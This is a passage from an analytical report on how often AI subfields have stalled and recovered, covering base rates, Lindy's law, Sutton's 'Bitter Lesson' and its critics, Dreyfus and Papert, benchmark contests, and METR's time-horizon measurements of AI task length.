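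Self-driving cars resemble chess more than translation or expert systems, because the technology kept improving even though confident forecasts were wrong by years. Chess forecasters could have extended the trend in ratings, but self-driving had no consistent measure to extend. Impressive demonstrations also hid how far a system was from the reliability it needed. The same problem affects comparisons between language models' benchmark scores and their performance on real work.

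### Dates for self-driving cars

| Period | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to 1995 | Early run, from first experiments to long motorway drives |
| 1995 to 2004 | Few groups and no common test, with a possible stall |
| 2004 to 2007 | Fast, through the DARPA races |
| 2009 to 2020 | Steady gains in testing, with deployment years behind forecasts |
| 2020 onwards | Driverless public service, still expanding in late 2026 |

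## How often subfields stalled, and for how long

The number of stalls in the six histories depends on whether doubtful stretches are included, such as the years between the long motorway drives of 1995 and DARPA's first race. A strict count includes only stalls with reasonably clear evidence of five or more flat years. A loose count adds every borderline or possible one. Many of the dates below could be wrong by several years.

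| Subfield | Run before the stall | Stall | What ended it | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958 to 1965 (7 years) | 1965 to 1986 (21 years) | Backpropagation | Strict and loose |
| Neural networks, second run | 1986 to late 1990s (about 12 years) | Late 1990s to 2006 or 2012 (8 to 15 years) | Large datasets, GPUs, better training | Loose only |
| Machine translation | 1954 to 1962 (8 years) | 1962 to 1990 (28 years) | Statistical translation | Strict and loose |
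| Speech recognition | 1952 to 2002 (50 years) | 2002 to 2011 (9 years) | Deep neural networks | Loose only |
| Expert systems | 1965 to 1987 (22 years) | 1987 onwards (39 years so far) | Nothing yet | Strict and loose |
| Chess | About 1960 to 2008 (48 years) | 2008 to 2013 (5 years) | Unclear | Loose only |
| Go | 1968 to late 1990s (about 30 years) | Late 1990s to 2006 (about 8 years) | Monte Carlo tree search | Loose only |
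| Self-driving cars | Mid-1980s to 1995 (about 10 years) | 1995 to 2004 (9 years) | DARPA's races | Loose only |

Three of the six subfields stalled on the strict count, a base rate of 50%, while all six did on the loose count, with eight stalls in total. Speech recognition is a borderline case. According to Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, Carnegie Mellon researchers found accuracy unchanged between 2001 and 2006, which would be exactly five flat years. But errors on telephone conversations were still falling slowly, so speech recognition doesn't count if a stall has to be a complete halt.

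The hazard rate also depends on how a stall is defined. The years in which each subfield was improving are counted up to 2017 for Go, 2018 for chess, 2025 for speech and 2026 for the rest. The strict count, which treats doubtful stalls as years of improvement, gives three stalls in about 335 years, or 0.9% a year. The loose count gives eight stalls in about 290 years, or 2.8% a year, which is three times as high.

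Both rates probably understate the risk that a period of fast progress will stall. Much of the time counted as progress was slow improvement, including the decades in which Go programs gained about half a rank a year. Trends that slow have little in common with the AI capability trends of 2026.

The three clear stalls lasted 21, 28 and at least 39 years. The doubtful ones were all much shorter, partly because a short flat period is harder to tell from a change of test or a gap in the record. The median of all eight is around ten years.

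### A rate from eleven technologies

The eleven technology records that AI Impacts collected are a larger sample, and nobody chose them for their place in AI's history. They include the fuel efficiency of tractors, the pulling power of locomotives, the land speed record and the longest bridge span. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. The hazard rate follows in three steps:

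1. Twenty-three periods averaging 20 years make 460 years of progress.
2. Progress stopped 18 times, once for each plateau, so the rate is 18/460, or about 4% a year.
3. At that rate a trend has a 92% chance of lasting two more years and an 82% chance of lasting five. The chance of a stop is therefore about 8% over two years and 18% over five.

In the same records, 12 of the 18 plateaus ended in renewed progress. Each of the 11 series opens with progress, so the other 12 of the 23 periods of progress must have followed a plateau. Twelve endings in about 380 flat years is 3.2% a year, and at that rate a new plateau has a 28% chance of ending within ten years. The median plateau lasted 18 years, but that is too low as a forecast, because at least three plateaus (tractors, steam power plants and crewed altitude) had not ended when the data did.

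The 4% figure rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky. It assumes that a three-year-old trend is no more likely to stop than a forty-year-old one. It also depends on where AI Impacts' researchers judged, by eye, that each plateau began. They counted two slowdowns in particle accelerators as plateaus, although progress never stopped. Reclassifying those two as progress lowers the rate to 3.3%.

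The calculation also treats the 18 stops as independent events. Eight of them began between 1933 and 1943, in technologies as different as tractors, bridges and aircraft. AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities, and the Depression may have had a similar effect. Without those eight stops, the rate is about 2% a year. A range of 2% to 4% therefore fits this sample better than a single number, though it does not account for whether AI is comparable to technologies such as locomotives.

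### An estimate from age alone

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers an estimate that doesn't rely on past cases. He suggests that people who distrust every detailed model of AI progress, including those that fit S-curves to recent data, default to Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander dates the current run from 2019, when researchers began scaling up language models, so it is about seven years old. He puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%.

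To derive that number, let T be the total number of years a trend will last, and suppose an observer comes across it at a random moment, when its age is t. The share of its life already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). The probability of that is t/(t + s). With t = 7 and s = 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

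The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in 1993 and applied it to subjects ranging from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the random-moment derivation holds for a trend of unknown age but fails once the observer knows the age, which is when the rule becomes useful. The forecast then depends on how long trends of that kind usually last. If every trend lasted exactly 20 years, a seven-year-old trend would have 13 years left, whatever the formula gave.

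Caves shows that the rule works for something of known age only if the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², a distribution with no typical duration. He recommends the rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale. To illustrate this, he listed his colleagues' dogs in 1999 and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at 2:1 in Gott's favour, that six dogs over ten years old would not live to twice their age. The rule gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

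The two methods can now stand side by side for a trend that is seven years old.

| Method | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI subfields, strict count (0.9% a year) | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Six AI subfields, loose count (2.8% a year) | 5% | 13% | 24% |
| Eleven technologies (about 4% a year) | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| Lindy's law, age 7 | 22% | 42% | 59% |

Lindy's law and the constant rate differ mainly in how they use a trend's age. Under Lindy's law the hazard rate is 1/t, where t is the trend's age in years, so it is 14% a year at age seven and falls to 4% at about 25. The constant rate ignores age and depends entirely on the reference class, in which progress typically lasts a couple of decades. Lindy's law therefore gives a much higher risk than the constant rate for a young trend, and a lower risk for a trend older than about 25 years.

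The six subfields offer a little evidence on which is right. On the strict count, two of the three stalls began within ten years of the start of a run, and the hazard rate fell from 2.4% a year in the first ten years to 0.4% afterwards. This fall matches Lindy's law in direction but not in size. On the loose count, the rate rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. Three stalls are too few to support a firm conclusion, but it is uncomfortable that the first runs of neural networks and machine translation ended after seven and eight years.

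The methods also measure different events. Alexander estimates the time until a trend "changes shape", which would include a gentle slowdown or even an acceleration. The technology rate counts only stops of five years or more. This difference alone would make Lindy's figure too high as an estimate of a stall.

Its precision is doubtful too. If the run began with AlexNet in 2012, it is 14 years old and the two-year figure falls to 12.5%. "On average" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the median or the mean. Under Alexander's formula, seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite because a few trends would last enormously long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long detectable signals from other civilisations might last, defines the law by the mean instead. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the chance of survival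 becomes the square of t/(t + s), and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40% for a seven-year-old run.

If a stall means five flat years, a two-year probability of around 10% seems a better starting point than 22%. This is a little above the technology rate because the trend is young. The evidence is thin enough that 5% or 20% would also be defensible.

### Jumps and the pace of recovery

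AI Impacts also searched for sudden jumps, which bear on how stalls end. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events in 37 technology trends that each delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. For example, over about a thousand years the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

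In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump of ten years or more. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the end of a stall may be easy to recognise, since a single result far above the old record would often start a new period of fast progress.

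A new run of fast progress may not last. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the temperature at which materials can conduct electricity without resistance by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier pace would have. The pace rose from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year, but a 27-year plateau began in 1988. The land speed record had been flat for 24 years when jet-powered cars arrived in the 1960s and raised its growth from under 2 miles per hour a year to 164. It went flat again in 1970, for 27 years. The Egyptians went from building structures of about 13 metres to a pyramid of 146.5 metres in roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

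These figures overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that its researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% of trends with a large and clear jump is an upper bound. Even in this sample, such jumps made up only about 14% of an average trend's total progress. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition around AlexNet, had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The AlexNet comparison is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years of results, but it suggests that AI subfields can recover by progressing faster, without a jump equal to a century of progress.

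### Subfields missing from the list

Three less famous subfields give some idea of how much the choice of cases matters. One of them, the Semantic Web, faded. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed adding descriptions of web pages' content in a formal language, so that software agents could reason about the pages and do errands for users, such as scheduling meetings or making purchases.

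Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, call this a forgotten wave of AI. Mentions of the term in books peaked between 2005 and 2010 and then declined. None of the 16 charts of AI history they reviewed includes this wave, and most show those years as an AI winter. One suggested reason for the omission is that researchers avoided the label "artificial intelligence", which had a bad reputation at the time.

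The languages for describing web content proved complex, and their logic conflicted with the assumptions of ordinary databases. For example, a database usually treats a missing fact as false, while the main Semantic Web language treats it as unknown. Search companies used some of the ideas in their knowledge graphs, which are large networks of linked facts. Agents never arrived in the planned form, and the ones people use now run on language models.

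The Semantic Web looks much like expert systems. It had a run of perhaps seven years, its grand aim failed, and other software absorbed parts of it. But the evidence is counts of books and papers, which measure interest rather than progress. Nobody scored Semantic Web agents on a common test, so the Semantic Web belongs only in the loose count.

Character recognition, by contrast, improved steadily after the cheque readers of the 1990s. No famous report criticised the subfield and no famous company collapsed with it, so it rarely appears in arguments about AI winters. It may be the more typical case, since the largest group of benchmark curves in Ott and colleagues' study also kept rising.

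Protein structure prediction had a much better record than any of the six cases. The task is to work out the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, in which they predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100. A random model gets 20 to 30, and a model above about 50 usually has the right overall fold.

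According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, predictions improved rapidly from a very low start in the early contests, but very little in most of the later ones before 2018. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed in 2018, described in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* about ten years of "almost absolute stagnation", up to about 2012, on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from. By these accounts, the early progress lasted roughly eight years and the stall ten to twelve.

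The organisers did not see a stall at the time. In 2007 *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* described the changes from one contest to the next as often modest, "but usually with a few notable advances", and reported that the accuracy of typical models built from a known relative had doubled since the first contest. This progress and the plateau can both be real, because they concern different proteins. On the hardest proteins, the plateau meets the strict definition of a stall, because about a hundred groups were entering the contests and there was plenty of room left to improve.

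The recovery came in two steps. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together over evolution, so correlated mutations across related proteins can help predict which parts are in contact. For years the best predictions were right only about 20% of the time, partly because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C are correlated even when they are far apart. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once could remove these false signals, and precision reached 47% in 2016. Deep neural networks, which treated the map of contacts as an image, then raised it to 70% in 2018.

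AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, won that year's contest by a wide margin. In the 2020 contest, its successor rivalled laboratory accuracy for about two-thirds of the targets, according to the next overview under the same title (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). By the 2024 contest, no competitor's best model of a single protein unit had the wrong fold, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*.

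Adding these three to the original six makes nine subfields, of which four stalled under the strict definition (44%) and eight under the loose one (89%). The range is almost as wide as before, which suggests that the definition matters more than the choice of cases. Three of the four strict stalls ended in a recovery. Like the original six, the three added subfields are not a random sample, since each was chosen to illustrate a kind of omission. A fair estimate would need a list of subfields drawn up in, say, 1980 or 1990, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

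### Recoveries with a shared cause

On the loose count, eight of the ten stalls in the nine subfields ended in a recovery. This is weaker evidence that stalls usually end than the count suggests, because four of the eight recoveries depended wholly or partly on one line of work. Backpropagation ended the first stall in neural networks in 1986. Deep neural networks, which learn by backpropagation, were later trained on fast chips and ended the second lull in neural networks and the slowdown in speech recognition. They also completed the recovery in protein structure prediction, where *Starting at Go* calls machine learning the final and most important ingredient.

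The protein case is partly independent, because better statistics had already more than doubled the precision of contact predictions by 2016. Machine translation recovered through a different idea, although its statistical methods came from the same IBM group that had worked on speech recognition. Computer Go recovered in 2006 through random playouts, which did not use neural networks.

Suppose a general method as powerful as deep learning had a 50% chance of appearing between 2000 and 2020. If that one discovery was enough to revive speech recognition, image recognition and protein prediction, all three would have recovered half the time. If each had needed a separate discovery with its own independent 50% chance, all three would have recovered only one time in eight. Three recoveries from one discovery are therefore much weaker evidence that the next stall will end than three separate discoveries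 would be. They show that one such method appeared, but not how often to expect another.

Dependence also affects estimates of how likely a new stall is. Most of the capability curves of 2026, including those in coding, mathematics and translation, track the same family of models, trained in similar ways by a few companies. If that method reached a limit, many curves would probably flatten at about the same time. Treating fifty rising benchmarks as independent would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that all of them keep rising and greatly overestimate the chance that at least some do.

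## What separated recoveries from dead ends

Neural networks and machine translation recovered from stalls of more than twenty years, but expert systems did not. Part of this difference comes from how the subfields are named. Machine translation is named after a task, so the subfield recovered when statistics replaced hand-written rules, although rule-based translation never caught up. A replacement for the rules in expert systems could not count as a recovery, because that subfield is named after its method. If it had been named "specialist advice from computers", language models would have ended its stall. Of the six cases, only neural networks are a method that stalled for decades and then recovered under its own name.

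The table compares five conditions that might explain why translation waited 28 years for a better method and speech recognition only about nine. Chess and Go have separate rows because their histories differ, and the second column concerns the method in use when the stall or slow period began. Many entries are judgements that others could reasonably make differently.

| Subfield | Improved with more compute and data | Cheap automatic score | Early demonstrations like real use | Use tolerates errors | Funding and demand lasted | Outcome |
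|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (first stall) | No | Partly | No | Mostly | No | Recovered |
| Machine translation | No | No | No | Mostly | Mostly not | Recovered |
| Speech recognition | Less and less | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Recovered from a borderline stall |
| Expert systems | No | No | Yes | Varied by task | Until about 1987 | Dead end |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear stall |
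| Go | Not until 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Recovered from a possible stall |
| Self-driving cars | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Slow progress |

None of the five conditions held in every recovery and failed in the dead end. Each also has at least one case that breaks it:

- **Compute and data:** Hidden Markov models improved with faster computers and more recordings for over twenty years, and speech recognition still nearly levelled off in the 2000s.
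- **Scoring:** Every game of Go has a winner, yet Go programs stayed weak for decades. Translation recovered while IBM's researchers were still judging its output by hand.
- **Demonstrations:** Experts checked XCON on real orders, a far more realistic test than the prepared sentences of 1954, but XCON's method was the one that never recovered.
- **Errors:** DEC used XCON while about a quarter of its orders had real faults, and the method stalled anyway. Self-driving cars have the least room for error and kept improving.
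- **Funding:** Neural networks recovered after most researchers and funders had left. Lenat's Cyc project paid staff for decades without reviving hand-written knowledge.

The condition about compute and data explains much better what ended the stalls. Backpropagation, statistical translation, deep speech networks and Monte Carlo tree search could all make better use of extra compute or data than the methods they replaced.

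### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), turned this pattern into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Compute keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if it were fixed. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold in twenty years. Building in what people know about the task is usually the quickest way to improve results within the project, but over twenty years a method that can use a thousand times more compute overtakes that approach.

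Sutton adds that built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated, and therefore harder to improve with extra compute. The knowledge-based method helps at first, then plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach based on search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Expert systems fit the pattern of early gains followed by a plateau just as well, though Sutton doesn't mention them.

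Statistical methods took longer to beat knowledge-based ones in speech recognition than Sutton's account suggests. He has them winning after a DARPA competition in the 1970s, but in 1976 the statistical entrant, Dragon, did far worse than Harpy, whose designers had written out its permitted sentences in advance. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of how AI researchers came to measure progress, dates the statistical victory in DARPA's contests to 1987 and 1988.

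### Objections to the lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that image-recognition networks succeeded partly because people had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from examples would have taken vastly more compute. People also design each network and label its training images, so Brooks thinks human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere.

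Deep Blue also fits Sutton's argument poorly. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen notes that it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert chess knowledge. One gave a rook extra credit when a pawn in its path was in a position to capture. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) makes a similar case from Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which still relies on a search method designed for games like chess, combined with a small neural network.

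Built-in structure can also stay useful as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it but don't otherwise change, and some of the networks had this symmetry built in. Those networks kept their advantage as scale increased, whereas Sutton's argument suggests it would shrink.

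These examples count against a strong version of the lesson more than a weak one. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The six cases roughly fit the soft reading. The hard reading doesn't fit AlexNet, which needed convolution, ReLUs and dropout as well as fast chips. Sutton's essay allows for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so Sutton probably doesn't hold the hard version.

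Rogers focuses on where the data come from. A Go program can generate millions of games by playing itself, so it needs only compute to produce data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". A method that could use more data can therefore still run short of it. Translation, speech and driving depend on data that somebody has to collect.

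Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. In all four of Sutton's examples a compute-heavy method eventually won, and the essay includes no compute-heavy failures, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built fast inference machines that were little used. Nielsen adds that progress in factoring large whole numbers has come much more from mathematical insight than from faster chips. He thinks that if Sutton replied that factoring isn't AI, he would in effect be defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly.

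*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports a similar objection from Csaba Szepesvári, who co-wrote the 2006 version of Monte Carlo tree search. He thinks AI's history is too short to show that more data and less structure works better, and that the lesson is that nobody can predict what will work. He seems right about the evidence. Go, speech and vision are also not independent confirmations, because deep learning contributed to all three.

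For anyone trying to forecast a stall, the most damaging objection is about time. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Backpropagation was popular by 1986, and AlexNet came 26 years later, so someone who believed in scaling neural networks in 1986 was correct but would have waited most of a career to find out. If the compute that a given sum buys doubled every two years, the money spent training AlexNet would have bought about 1/8,000 as much compute in 1986, and a training run of five or six days would have taken more than a century.

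Nielsen also guesses that a 1997 version of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. If so, the approach that wins in the long run can be the wrong choice for decades. Sutton's rule is therefore a decent guide to what kind of method will end a stall, but it doesn't help predict when the stall will end.

### Dreyfus and the first step

Sutton's account assumes that every task is eventually solved. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted this as early as the first translation and chess programs. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In 1957, the Logic Theorist program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. By 1960, a chess program that Simon had co-written had lost to a ten-year-old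 beginner, and the designer of a geometry program had written that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine did so in that time.

The argument built on this pattern has four steps:

1. AI researchers assume that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are, so that all of them lie on one continuum.
2. If that is true, success with simple activities is progress towards the difficult ones.
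3. But activities differ in kind. Some consist of applying explicit rules, and others, such as understanding a sentence, depend on context that nobody can spell out.
4. Success with rule-like activities is therefore no evidence about the rest.

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. People eventually turned lead into gold by changing atomic nuclei, not by improving the alchemists' recipes. Dreyfus also compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and takes each higher branch as progress. Koch and Peterson credit the logician Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake "the fallacy of the first step".

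The fullest early reply to Dreyfus was *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) by Seymour Papert, who published *Perceptrons* with Minsky a year later. Papert objects that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Dreyfus also never said how to measure stagnation, and took most of his evidence from the earliest published programs. By the time Papert's reply appeared, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt had beaten Dreyfus.

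Papert also disputed the supposed differences in kind. Dreyfus had put checkers among the activities that computers could master because he thought a program could examine every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert calculated that this would take more than a year for one move, even with only five legal moves per position and a microsecond for each possibility. Checkers programs played well without looking nearly that far ahead, so checkers differed from chess in size rather than in kind. If AI was as hard as Dreyfus believed, the failure of a few small programs, each of which had taken less work than a new programming language, was unsurprising and proved very little.

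Chess developed as Papert expected. Its programs used the same basic search from the 1960s to Deep Blue, and each increase in compute made them stronger, so the early work led to the later success. Translation mostly went as Dreyfus expected. The codes of 1954 were a dead end, and progress had to wait for a different idea. Dreyfus had suggested that such tasks needed a new kind of machine, one that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus had ruled out.

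Neither Dreyfus nor Papert could tell in advance which subfields would recover and which were dead ends. Dreyfus called translation totally intractable and put chess and Go together in a class that computers could handle only to a small extent. Translation began to recover before a computer won the chess championship, which happened about twenty years before the equivalent win in Go. Papert declared that "there is no stagnation" when both translation and neural networks had stalled. He also accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable because one algorithm had failed. A year later, Papert and Minsky did much the same when they guessed that perceptrons with more layers would be sterile.

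A first step is on a continuous path if the same method keeps improving with more resources. Researchers can test this, which is better than judging the first step by how impressive it looks.

### Benchmark competitions

Papert's question about how to measure progress had no good answer until the 1980s. DARPA had attached few conditions to its grants. Koch and Peterson quote an account in which DARPA managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which every team would run its program on data it had never seen. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods.

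The first contest, in speech recognition, took place in 1987 between a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The hidden Markov model won narrowly, then won decisively the next year, when five more teams entered. The method was more than ten years old by then. Linguists had called it "dumb engineering", according to one of the people who built BBN's system, but the contest made it very hard to dismiss.

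Competitions then spread to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. Koch and Peterson think these competitions rescued a field whose researchers could not settle their arguments, but also led to a "monoculture" in which nearly everyone builds larger neural networks. If a researcher's reputation depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to start from the current winner and change it slightly. Large companies also prefer this approach, because adding data and compute gives a fairly predictable return and looking for a new idea does not.

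The evidence comes from 45 interviews and from 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, sorted by keyword into five approaches. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the publication rate for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

The narrowing looks real, but benchmarks are only part of the explanation. Koch and Peterson themselves describe the first 25 years of competitions as varied, with decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks each popular at different times. After 2012, one method began to win nearly everywhere. Researchers would probably have moved to it under any system that rewarded results, although perhaps less completely.

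Shared tests could shorten stalls or prolong them. A shared test helps people notice a better method quickly, which should shorten a stall, but somebody has to be working on that method. Neural network research survived the 1970s because a few people, such as Grossberg, kept working on it. A field in which almost everyone uses the same approach may have fewer such people. Protein structure prediction had an excellent blind test from 1994, but progress on its hardest targets still stalled for about a decade.

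### What people could have seen beforehand

In each of the three clear stalls, someone had described the obstacle in print two to four years before progress stopped, going by this report's approximate dates. In 1961 and 1962, Hawkins and Rosenblatt pointed out the problem of training neural networks with several layers. In 1960, Bar-Hillel wrote that machine translation researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones". In 1984, Polit described the cost of maintaining the expert system XCON.

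Warnings are easy to make, though, and people remember the ones that came true. Pierce was just as confident about speech recognition in 1969, and it improved for most of the next thirty years. Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Brooks wrote in 2019 that ever larger training runs were not a sustainable way forward, and deep learning has advanced a great deal since then. A published obstacle is a reason to examine a trend more closely, but only weak evidence that the trend will stall.

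Measurements were a more reliable guide than warnings. Thompson's experiments with Belle showed in the 1970s that faster chips would help chess programs, and Go programmers could see that faster chips did little for theirs. By 2003, about a year after the slowdown in speech recognition began and seven years before Fortner's essay, Hain and colleagues had found that adding recordings helped less and less. People could also see early how much error a task would tolerate, since road death rates were public long before anyone promised a self-driving taxi.

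The end of a stall was much harder to foresee. Papert's memo separates absolute limits on what any machine can do from "theory barriers", where nobody knows how to proceed, "economic barriers", where people know how but can't afford it, and "people barriers", where too few capable researchers are available. An economic barrier allows a rough forecast because someone can extend the trend in costs, which worked for chess to within a few years. A theory barrier doesn't allow such a forecast. Rosenblatt knew exactly what was missing in 1962 but could not have guessed that finding it would take until 1986.

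People also couldn't easily tell in advance which alternatives would succeed. Dragon's approach looked like a clear loser in 1976 but dominated speech recognition ten years later. When phrase-based systems led machine translation, researchers proposed several replacements. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), neural translation made some of these obsolete, including explicit models of grammar and meaning, while others became its foundation.

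### How much six cases can establish

Six cases are too few to test five explanations. If each condition were equally likely to hold or fail in each of the three clear stalls, the chance that a given condition would hold in both recoveries and fail in expert systems would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. With five unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one would separate the cases perfectly by luck is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%, so a perfect fit in the table would not have been surprising.

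Some of the conditions are also related, since researchers can more easily tell whether compute helps when they have a score that is quick to measure. The entries may be biased too, because anyone filling them in already knows how each case turned out and can easily decide in hindsight that a demonstration was unrealistic.

The biggest gap in this comparison is that it has only one clear dead end, expert systems. Anything unusual about them, from the cost of Lisp machines to the habits of their managers, could explain the outcome as well as the five conditions do. The Semantic Web is the closest to a second example, but its stall is too poorly measured to show which explanation is right.

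## Whether current capability curves show a slowdown

The best-known curve of recent AI progress comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. It plots each leading model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon grew from about a second in 2019 to about twelve hours in early 2026. A stall would eventually bend this curve, and since February 2026 researchers have disagreed about whether it has already bent.

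### How METR estimates a time horizon

The measure dates from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and asks an expert for an estimate if it has no usable times. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

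p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

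Horizons can be far shorter outside software. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### From seven months to under four

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling time for three starting dates.

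| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth sped up on both sets of tasks. Some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks, because horizons on the new set are 35% and 57% lower for two GPT-4 versions and 55% higher for GPT-5. The figures since 2024 are also based on few models.

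A forum post about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa's statement that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper implies a doubling every 3.5 months. Starting from twelve hours in February 2026, the trend would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours, or 3.8 doublings) around May 2028 if horizons doubled every seven months, and around April 2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months.

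### Why the tests ran out

By early 2026 METR had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31. Once a model succeeds on many of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

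Alexander Barry of METR (2026) tested how much the analysis affects the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model at about 12 hours. Excluding tasks whose text is public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowered it to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record, because removing failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

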